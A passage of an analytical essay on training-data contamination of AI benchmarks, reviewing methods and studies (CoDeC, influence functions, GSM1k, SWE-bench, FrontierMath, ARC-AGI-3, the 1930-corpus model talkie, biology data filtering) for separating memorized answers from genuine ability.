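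That figure is probably much too high. Reddy M and Karmakar compare the results with random guessing, but a model can often work out a missing word from its sentence, or a missing option from the other three. If the options are 10, 20 and 40, 30 is a good guess. A fair comparison would use newly written questions. One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, never reproduced an option exactly but produced the most partial matches. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual form of memorization, but a fault in how they collected or scored its replies seems more likely, because it also answered only 29.2% of a sample of the original four-option questions correctly, barely better than chance.

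When the same researchers searched the web for the questions, they flagged only 13.8% of them. A web search can also be wrong, because a page may be online but not in the corpus, and the search engine may miss pages that are in it.

**Watching the effect of examples.** Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a method called CoDeC, which judges a whole dataset rather than single questions. It measures the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of each text x, first alone and then after another text from the same dataset:

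Δ(x) = log-probability with the example − log-probability without it

The CoDeC score is the percentage of texts for which Δ(x) is negative, meaning that adding an example from the dataset lowers the model's confidence. If the dataset is new to the model, an example usually raises confidence by showing what such texts look like. If the model trained on the dataset, an example adds little and may interfere with recall, so confidence falls more often. The method requires token probabilities, and a stable estimate takes about 100 texts.

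On models with known training data, CoDeC ranked datasets from the training data above unseen ones in 99.9% of comparisons, while three older methods did so in 76–90%. The unseen datasets were all newer than the models, so the age difference could have helped CoDeC tell them apart here too. But the researchers also trained models on datasets they chose, and the score for each dataset rose above 90%, which age can't explain.

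Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, either because the training data contains closely related material or because the texts are so varied that an example is noise. Zawalski and colleagues therefore suggest comparing several models on the same dataset and treating scores above 80% as a warning. After they trained a model on part of MMLU, questions from the rest of MMLU also got high scores. A high score may mean that the model trained on similar questions, so it can't show that any particular question was in the corpus.

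### Which abilities depend on closely matching text

Some researchers have tried to trace whole abilities, rather than single answers, to the training data. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, took phrases from test questions and paired them with phrases of related meaning from the answers. For each pair they calculated

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents containing both ÷ occurrences of the question phrase

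They then measured how closely the model's probabilities followed these figures. If a model mostly reproduces associations from its corpus, the two should rise and fall together.

Wang and colleagues found that on trivia questions, the probabilities models gave to answers correlated with how often matching phrase pairs appeared in the training corpus. The rank correlation was above 0.35 and grew with model size. On MMLU it was weaker and shrank as models grew, and on translation and school mathematics it was not significant. The models still translated better for languages with more matching phrase pairs in the corpus, but the larger ones also produced more pairs that never occurred there. This suggests that they had learned to translate from the data rather than memorizing translations.

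The mathematics result provides little evidence, because the study's main models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. These were Pythia models with at most 12 billion parameters, trained on about 207 billion tokens, less than a twentieth the size of the OLMo 2 corpus.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, chose mathematics that their models could do: two-step arithmetic, slopes of lines and simple equations. Instead of counting matches, they estimated how much each document had affected an answer. The direct way would be to retrain the model without the document, which is too expensive to do for millions of documents. They used an approximation called an influence function:

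influence of document x on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f measures how well the model predicts the answer, and L is the training error on the document. The gradients ∇ give the rates at which f and L change with the parameters, and H describes the curvature of the total training error. The result estimates how f would change if the document counted slightly more in training.

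For each of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, the researchers ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, it appeared twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. The researchers found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers weren't simply missing. The influential documents for reasoning questions tended to show a method instead. For the larger model, documents that explained how to calculate a slope, or contained code to do it, ranked in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, as one would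 expect if the model had learned a procedure and applied it to new numbers.

Ruis and colleagues searched only 2.5 billion tokens of the corpus, and they acknowledge that their sample might have missed rare documents that influence reasoning most. They consider this unlikely for such basic arithmetic, which seems right, but it would be more likely for a difficult proof. Neither study examined the data from later training, and both used models much smaller than current ones. Still, the studies show that even models from 2024 and earlier could depend on their training data without looking up answers in it. The reproduction objection applies best to factual questions, though recall is often all that those questions require.

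### The case of Olmo 3 and the logic puzzles

Olmo 3 is a good test case because its training data is public. Its developer reports that the finished assistant solves 32.9% of the ZebraLogic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the puzzles, with their solutions, in the data for the last stage of training, so the assistant may have only reproduced the solutions.

However, if the model could recite all those solutions, it would score at least 49.5%. Its higher score, which Spiesberger and colleagues measured themselves, was 36.9%, so it failed at least a quarter of the puzzles in its training data. This is probably because this last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model normally writes its own attempts and a program rewards those that match the stored solution, so the model doesn't learn to predict the solution's text. Even when the researchers trained it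 directly on exact copies of the puzzles with worked answers, it solved fewer than half of them.

The developer also reports that the assistant scored 18% after its first stage of training, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after the third. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of the puzzles in the second stage's data, so they attribute that rise to better general reasoning. They attribute the last 4.5 points to training on the puzzles themselves. This is plausible, though the third stage could also have improved the assistant's general skill.

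The objection is therefore a good reason not to use 32.9% as the model's success rate on new logic puzzles, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that the model merely recited solutions. Its success rate on new puzzles of this kind is probably closer to 28%. That estimate is uncertain because most of the base model's training text hasn't been searched. Testing the model on newly generated puzzles would improve the estimate more than further searching.

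## Testing on changed and unseen questions

A model can't recall the answer to a question that nobody had written when its training ended. Writing new questions is one of four main ways to keep recall from supplying the answer:

| Design | What it controls for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording or renumbering published questions | Recall of the exact question or its answer | The new version may be harder, and a memorized method may still work |
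| Questions written after the training cutoff | Recall of both question and answer | New questions may repeat old ones, and later models will train on them |
| Privately held questions | The same, while the questions stay secret | Questions can leak during testing, and outsiders can't check them for errors |
| Tasks whose rules appear only during the test | Recall of answers and of methods made for that task | Practice on similar tasks may help, and the software around the model affects the score |

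### Changed questions

The MATH-500 question from the Qwen2.5 experiment was how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The answer is 7. If a researcher changes 24 to 36, the method stays the same but the answer becomes 8, so a model that has only memorized the answer will still give 7. Changing 24 to 5,040 makes the answer 59, but it also makes the question harder, because there are many more divisors to count. A model that fails this version may have memorized the original, or it may just be bad at counting divisors.

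Rewording a question without changing its numbers is a weaker test than changing the numbers, because a model that has linked the answer to the problem's meaning can recall it however the question is worded.

The same ambiguity affects one of the best-known results of this kind. In 2024, researchers at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, into templates with variable names and numbers. Models generally scored lower when the numbers changed, as one would expect if they had memorized some of the originals, but larger numbers also make arithmetic harder. The researchers then added irrelevant remarks, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five kiwis, and scores fell by as much as 65%. This is a weakness, but it isn't evidence of memorization, since a model that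 had never seen GSM8K could make the same mistake.

To separate new from harder, researchers can give both versions to people, or to models of similar ability that didn't train on the originals:

excess drop = (original score − changed score) for the suspected model − (original score − changed score) for the comparison group

If the suspected model drops 12 points and the comparison group drops 8, at most about 4 points are left for memorization to explain.

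Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tried a version of this test on eight open code models and 19 sets of programming tasks. They made small but increasingly strong changes to each input and measured a model's sensitivity as its largest drop in performance from one level of change to the next. They assume that performance falls abruptly when a model relies on recall and gradually when it relies on skill. For example, GPT-4o's completion of a Shakespeare poem collapsed when they slightly corrupted the text, but its completion of a recent BBC article worsened gradually.

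Djiré and colleagues accept that high sensitivity can also mean a model lacks the knowledge to handle the changed version. Their most surprising result was low sensitivity on Defects4J and CVEFixes, which many researchers suspect have leaked. Sensitivity on Defects4J was 0.2–0.4, compared with 0.5–0.8 for other sets of program repairs. They suggest that the models may be generalizing from these datasets. That is possible, but a model that does badly on the original question also has little performance to lose, so low sensitivity is reassuring only where the original score was good.

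### New questions and secret questions

Also in 2024, researchers at Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a private set of about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models did about equally well on both. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorization rather than a difference in difficulty. So contamination had inflated some scores but explained little of the leading models' success.

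Writing new questions is expensive, and once published they can end up in the training data of later models. Some tests therefore collect recent contest problems and score each model only on those that appeared after its training cutoff. This depends on the developer reporting the cutoff correctly, including for the later stages of training. Contests also vary in difficulty, so a lower score on this year's contest than on last year's isn't by itself evidence of recall of last year's problems. A new problem may also be an old one in different words.

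Keeping test questions secret makes them useful for longer, but the secrecy isn't complete. To test a commercial model, researchers usually have to send the questions to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to keep them for training. If the model can search the web, it may find a published answer during the test, even if that answer wasn't in its training data.

### How much leaked questions raise a score

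Researchers can best measure the effect of a leak by creating one deliberately. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of five sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set added. The test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, about 1.4 million tokens in total. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla ratio, which is roughly the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed amount of computing.

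With 10 copies or fewer, the models solved almost nothing, as did the models with no copies. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

The researchers then reworded the problems without changing the numbers, and separately changed the numbers without changing the wording. Either change eliminated the whole gain. Even with 316 copies in the corpus, the contaminated models solved at most one reworded problem in 5,000 and none of the renumbered ones. They had memorized solutions without learning any mathematics they could use on other problems. But the models were too small to solve such problems at all without a leak, so the experiment can't show how a leak affects a model that already has some skill. Olmo 3, which is far larger, did improve on murder mysteries whose duplicates it had never trained on.

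The leaks were also very large relative to the training data. The biggest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of its corpus. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a single copy would be about one part in ten million.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a more alarming claim about single copies. They fitted the models' prediction error on the test solutions, L, to a standard formula

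L(C) = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computing used in training and E is the error that would remain with unlimited computing. Almost all models trained with even one copy had a lower error than the E they estimated for a clean corpus. On this measure, one copy was worth more than an infinite amount of extra computing. However, E comes from extrapolating a curve fitted to five small models. And prediction error isn't the score, which hardly moved until the corpus contained many more copies.

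**Length and randomness.** A model that recites a solution has to get every token right, or nearly so. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the error on the t-th token of a memorized solution usually followed

Lₜ ≈ E + A · t^(−α)

with different constants from those above. The error falls as the model gets further into the text, because it has more to recognize. Adding up the errors gives the probability of reciting a solution of T tokens:

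P(T) ≈ exp[ −E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) ]

If E is clearly above zero, this probability falls exponentially with length. With E = 0.01, the first term alone reduces it to about 37% at 100 tokens and 2% at 400. If E is about zero and α is at most 1, the probability still falls towards zero, but more slowly. If E is about zero and α is greater than 1, the probability levels off at exp(−A/(α − 1)), so a heavily contaminated model can recite solutions of any length.

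How much a model recites also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token. With 1,000 copies in the corpus, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40, down to the level of the clean models. With 10 copies or fewer, it roughly halved them. In the largest model, with 316 copies, the same change reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on 400-token solutions.

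High temperature, which Schaeffer and colleagues call a "truth serum", would be hard to use as a test of an ordinary model. Randomness also hurts models that solve problems properly, and a model that needs to recall only a single letter or number has few chances to go wrong.

**Further training.** What a model learns after a leak matters as much as the leak. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted questions from seven multiple-choice tests into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, and kept 10,000 other questions out for comparison. At the Chinchilla ratio, the percentages of correct answers were:

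| Model size | Not leaked | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies had a clear effect here, but ten copies of MATH barely changed scores. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice test only requires the model to give the right option a higher probability than about three others, whereas a MATH problem requires it to produce a whole solution.

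When Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model on more data, the leak had less effect. Twelve copies of each question raised the model's score by 18 points when it was trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of data, but made no detectable difference at 15 times that amount. In another run, they inserted all the copies early and then continued training on clean text. After five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text, even questions with 144 copies had no advantage left.

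This only worked with new text. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, some of the advantage remained. Questions spread evenly through training had more effect than those bunched near the beginning or the end.

They got a similar result with OLMo-7B, an older relative of Olmo 3 that is several times larger than the models they trained from scratch. They took a half-trained version and trained it on four copies of every question from four tests, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Its scores on two of the tests were not significantly different from the clean model's, and about 2 points of the gain remained on the other two.

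*The Contamination Paradox* explains why leaked tests sometimes have a large effect and sometimes a negligible one. It argues that memorization depends on a model's capacity and on how much its training error would fall if it memorized the test. That reduction depends on the test's share of the training tokens, not just the number of copies, so a hundred copies matter much less in a corpus a thousand times larger.

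Developers now train most models far beyond the Chinchilla ratio of training data to model size, so a few copies of test questions early in training probably have little effect on their scores. Copies in the last stages of training could still affect scores, because little new text follows them. The exact copies of Olmo 3's logic puzzles were in its final stage.

Further training can also lower a contaminated model's test score while improving its ability. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models further on MATH's separate practice problems. Models with little contamination then predicted the test solutions better, but models that had trained on more than 10 copies of the test predicted them worse. On problems with changed numbers, the extra training helped in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models had learned some mathematics while forgetting the test.

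### Correcting a score for leaks

If researchers know which questions leaked, they can drop them and score the rest. Often they have only an estimate of the share. Let s be the overall score, f the share of questions that leaked, a the accuracy on those questions and c the accuracy on the clean ones. Then s = f·a + (1 − f)·c, so

c = (s − f·a) / (1 − f)

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark, 30% of the questions leaked into its training data, and it answers 95% of the leaked ones correctly. Its accuracy on the clean questions is (0.80 − 0.30 × 0.95) / 0.70, or about 74%.

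The leak has therefore inflated the score by about 6 points, if leaked and clean questions are equally difficult. If the leaked questions were easier, and the model would have solved 85% of them anyway, it would have scored about 77% on a leak-free test, and the inflation is only 3 points. Famous questions are more likely to leak and may well be easier, so the 6-point estimate may be too high.

The answer is also very sensitive to f, so anyone who discounts a score for contamination needs a good estimate of how much leaked. For the MMLU exam, Reddy M and Karmakar's web search flagged 13.8% of questions, while their memory tests flagged 72.5%. If s = 80% and a = 95%, clean accuracy is 78% using the first figure and 40% using the second.

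Models don't always memorize leaked questions, so their accuracy on those questions needs measuring too. Bordt and colleagues' largest model correctly answered only 67.6% of the questions that appeared four times in its training data. If 30% of a test had leaked to it with four copies of each question, its score would have risen by less than 5 points.

Chance adds further uncertainty. If 350 of a test's 500 questions are clean, a clean accuracy of 74% has a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way, not counting uncertainty about f or a.

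### SWE-bench: leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of programming ability. It has 500 tasks from public Python projects. In each, the model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the test. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months.

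OpenAI gave two reasons: some hidden tests reject correct solutions, which lowers scores, and some solutions are in the training data, which raises them.

To look for faulty tests, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the instructions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose those 138 tasks for being ones that models struggled with. The tasks found to be faulty make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the tasks that OpenAI didn't audit may contain more. Epoch AI, a research group that does its own runs of the benchmark, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench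 Verified*. The page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

To check whether tasks had leaked into training data, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three models could reproduce parts of some original repairs or task descriptions. Gemini, given only a task's identification number, supplied the exact replacement code and line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them to the models, so OpenAI used another model to check whether this had happened in the strongest cases.

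This is convincing evidence that some tasks leaked to each model. But OpenAI didn't say how many, so nobody can use its findings to correct a score with the formula above.

The two faults also interact, because a task with an unstated requirement is nearly impossible for a programmer who has only the instructions but easy for one who remembers the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter called "edit_only", which the hidden tests required and the instructions didn't clearly mention. Leaks can therefore help most on the tasks that separate the best models. Success on the faulty tasks also suggests a leak, since skill alone can hardly explain it.

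Epoch AI blocks network access during its runs and deletes the project history that comes after each fault report. This stops a model from looking up the human solution during the test, but it doesn't affect what the model learned in training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its leak check on that benchmark found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete repair. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, but for a different reason. It estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Its reviewers found misleading instructions, overly strict tests, and tests so lenient that incomplete repairs pass.

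The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's more cautious count put the broken tasks at 27.4%. Those shares total 107.7%, so the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the set. Lenient tests would explain some of those passes, and recall of answers from training data or lucky guesses about unstated requirements might also contribute. The broken tasks make the score a poor measure of programming ability, though no one has shown that the answers leaked.

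### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. Mathematicians wrote its research-level problems for the test, with answers that a program can check and a model is unlikely to guess. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* gives a score of 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), that score is for a corrected set of 43 problems, which Epoch AI published in June after finding errors across the collection.

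Epoch AI keeps the FrontierMath problems off the public web, so they are unlikely to enter training data through ordinary web scraping. But OpenAI paid for the creation of the benchmark, and Epoch AI has disclosed that OpenAI has access to many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch AI holds others back. This makes the test less private for OpenAI than for its competitors.

Under the correction formula, if OpenAI had access to 60% of the problems and Astra solved all of those from memory, it would still have had to solve 94% of the rest to score 97.6% overall. With access to 80%, it would have had to solve 88% of the rest. When a score is this close to the maximum, only a leak of nearly all the problems could hide a poor result on the others. A separate score on the problems that Epoch AI held back would still be better evidence, but with 43 problems in total, it would rest on very few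 cases.

If the held-back problems stayed secret, the score rules out recall of their answers. Astra may still have trained on many similar problems and on the research papers that contain the needed techniques. A model that applies known techniques to a new problem is generalizing, though less far than one that invents a technique. Tier 4 problems also have known answers, and the scoring program checks only the final answer. A model can sometimes find the right number by calculating examples and spotting a pattern, without being able to prove that the number is correct. Open research problems are a stricter test in this respect.

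### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the latest successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles, consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out what the actions do and what the goal is, and then reach it. People can solve all the games. A model that had memorized every published puzzle would still have to discover the rules of a new game by playing it.

The test conditions made a large difference to Astra's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the foundation that runs the test, reports two results on its semi-private games, which it doesn't publish but does use to test commercial models. They differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game:

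| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Best score | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long histories compressed | 99.9% | $18,817 |

The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The 37-point difference did come from the harness, but ARC Prize describes the adapter as letting the model reuse its own earlier work, which is different from supplying solutions. Because both runs used the same model, a difference in training data can't explain the gap. The standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can do when properly equipped.

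ARC Prize reports that Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so blind trial and error is unlikely to explain its success.

Other models have since reached similar scores. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports results from December for three newer systems:

| Model | Standard harness | With a provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
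| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal writes for a small news site, so these figures are less reliable than ARC Prize's own. If they are correct, they also rebut a complaint in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that rival developers have no access to the adapter, because Google's Gemini scored highly with one.

Training on similar games could still explain much of this success. Some ARC-AGI-3 games are public, and a developer could build thousands more like them and reward a model for winning. The model might learn habits that work in most such games, such as trying each action once, recording what changed and looking for an object that marks the goal. It could still handle new games of this kind, but its success would be weaker evidence of the efficient learning that Chollet wanted his puzzles to measure.

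ARC Prize itself doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. It notes that the games are closed and predictable in ways the real world is not, according to Live Science. Researchers could measure the effect of practice by building games on quite different principles and testing the same models on them without further training. If the models' scores dropped much more than people's did, the skill would be specific to the original style of game.

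## Training a model without the material

The most direct way to find out what a model could do without a particular body of text is to remove that text from the training data, train the model again from scratch and repeat the test. Searching the corpus shows only what the model could have copied, and testing it on new questions shows only whether it can answer them without having seen the exact problem.

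### How a removal experiment works

Researchers train two models with the same architecture, size and amount of training. The only intended difference is that one corpus lacks the disputed material, so

effect of the material = score with it − score without it

This difference is easier to interpret as a share of the first model's margin over guessing. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%. If the first model scores 50% and the second 25%, all the ability that the test detected depended on the removed material. If the second model scores 40%, the share that depended on it is (50 − 40) / (50 − 25), or 40%.

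Both models have to train on the same amount of text. If researchers remove 8% of a corpus without replacing it, the second model may do worse just because it trained on less text. They therefore add other text or repeat some of what is left.

A drop in the score shows that the model needed the removed material, but not that it copied from it. A model trained without any French can't write French, yet a model trained with French can write new sentences. The experiment therefore tests different things depending on how much the researchers remove. Removing one proof, along with its copies and paraphrases, tests whether the model recalled that proof, while removing all of mathematics tests whether the model could reinvent the subject. The largest experiments have removed whole subjects or periods, so they are better evidence of how far abilities transfer than of where any single answer came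 from.

If a model trained without the material scores at least as well as the original, the material wasn't needed for that score, though the original may still have used it. The original could recite a result that the new model has to work out, and both would get full marks on a test that checks only answers.

Retraining a large commercial model for every disputed answer would be far too expensive, so researchers mostly use small models. But if a small model can't do a task even when trained on the relevant material, removing that material can't show whether the ability depends on it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that their models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters did too badly on medical exams to show whether removing medical text had any effect.

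Removal is also never complete. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on English documents. It learned some basic French from French phrases in a few of those documents. Even a perfect filter leaves related material behind. A corpus without medical texts still contains biology textbooks and novels with sick characters, so an ability that remains after filtering may come from these rather than from reasoning.

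### A model from 1930

A drastic way to keep a subject out of a model's training data is to use only text written before the subject existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Electronic computers didn't exist then, so the corpus should contain no programs in any modern language. The researchers tested whether such a model could learn to program in Python from a few examples.

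They used HumanEval, a test that describes short Python functions and asks for the code. They put randomly chosen Python functions into the prompt as examples and gave each model 100 attempts at each problem, counting it as solved if any attempt worked. They tested these "vintage" models at increasing scale and compared each with a model of the same architecture trained on web text, which includes code.

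The vintage models did far worse than their twins, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct solutions were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt. In one problem, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write a function that decodes it. Talkie copied the code and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

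Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but 100 attempts is a generous allowance. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

At p = 5%, this is over 99%. Talkie could have earned credit for the decoder even if it usually copied the plus sign and wrote a minus sign once in every 20 attempts. A more informative test would count how often it wrote a minus sign here and in similar problems where a plus sign was correct.

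Still, talkie can't have recalled these programs from its corpus if the corpus contained no Python. It got the language from the prompt and the arithmetic from older text, and combined them. This closely fits what Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues call context-directed extrapolation.

The poor overall result shows that models of this size need to train on code before they can program well, not that modern models recall their programs from memory. A person who had never seen a program might not do much better than talkie with only a handful of examples and no explanations, and Levine and colleagues report no such comparison. The result is also little evidence about larger models, since even talkie's planned successor would only match GPT-3, a model from 2020.

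Talkie and its twin differ in more than the age of their texts. People or machines had to transcribe every page in talkie's corpus from paper. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The two corpora also cover different subjects. On standard tests, talkie scored lower than its twin overall, but about half the gap disappeared when the researchers dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930. It did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy. The lack of code in talkie's corpus surely explains most of the difference in programming, but a twin trained on web text without code would be a better control.

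**Later facts in an old corpus.** Levine and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that vintage models are "contamination-free by construction". An earlier 7-billion-parameter version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The researchers had used a classifier to remove documents containing anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930*, such facts can get in when a 1925 book carries a preface from a 1960 edition or a library catalogue gives the wrong date. Modern transcription software also sometimes inserts recent facts that aren't on the page.

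These leaks appear to be small. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces another historical model, compares how well several models predict text from before and after their cutoffs. The prediction error of talkie's base model rises 41%, from 1.14 bits per byte on earlier text to 1.61 on later text. The error of Llama 3.1 8B, which has a 2023 cutoff, rises 42%. Talkie's corpus therefore seems to end about as sharply as an ordinary model's, though the comparison isn't exact, because changes in style also make later text harder to predict.

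But an average over many texts can hide the few documents that teach a model one particular fact. This matters for another experiment by Levine and colleagues, which measured how low a probability talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The events became harder to predict after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the difficulty levelled off. The researchers hope to use such measurements to study forecasting. Events of the 1930s and 1940s would be easier to predict than those of later decades if a model could partly anticipate the near future, but also if its corpus contained leaked facts about Roosevelt and the war.

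A few leaked facts probably don't affect the Python result. If much code had leaked into the corpus, talkie would probably have solved problems that need more than one line of code.

Levine and colleagues planned to release the larger successor in summer 2026. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark published in September that measures how well models represent the past, still used the 13-billion-parameter talkie. When it scored models by the probabilities they gave to possible answers, talkie's base model did best in every category. Models trained mostly on recent text sometimes did worse than guessing, probably because they favoured modern-sounding wording. Training one of the weaker models further on text from the period improved its results considerably.

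### Removing hazardous biology

A cutoff date removes far more than one subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried a narrower removal, aimed at biological knowledge related to weapons. They tested whether data filtering (removing chosen material before training) could make openly published models safer. Their experiment also tests how much this knowledge depends on particular texts.

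They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on the full corpus and the others on filtered versions. The final stage of training, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used a larger share of instructional and specialist text.

The full filter works in two stages:

1. A program looks for words from a list of technical terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus.
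2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates whether each one contains the unwanted knowledge. The researchers remove those that score above a threshold.

The first stage takes little computing because it only matches words, and it clears more than 90% of documents. The classifier therefore needed less than 1% of the computing used to train a model.

The researchers' "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. A "weak" version used the same word list for the main stage but added the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. The classifier judged nearly half of the flagged documents in the final stage to be acceptable, so the strong filter must have removed a lot of ordinary biology too, and its effect can't all be due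 to the loss of hazardous material.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts related to biological threats but not dangerous in themselves. The test is seriously flawed because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore kept only 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options together. They measured the probability the model gave each answer separately, corrected for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

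On this second version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they also scored below the unfiltered model but didn't fall as far toward the level of guessing. Filtering had no noticeable effect on the other abilities tested, which included common sense about physical objects, reading comprehension, and exams in 53 subjects outside biology.

This is good evidence that the unfiltered model depended on the removed texts for these facts. However, that model was weak. The researchers stopped training when it scored just above 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, not far above the score from always choosing the longest answer. A stronger model might have worked out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained.

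In another experiment, the researchers used a language model to rewrite the removed papers with false information, then added the rewritten papers to the training data. They expected scores to fall further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. Since false statements can't teach correct facts, the researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing made the models better at guessing. A small rise or fall in scores on these tests therefore isn't enough to show that a model has gained or lost knowledge.

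### Filtering individual tokens

Removing whole documents is crude. A news report about a war may contain two sentences about a disease, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole report. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They chose medicine because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities.

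A classifier first labels each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. There are then two ways to filter. In *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In *removal*, the model isn't trained to predict them either, and a blank marker replaces each one so that the model never reads it.

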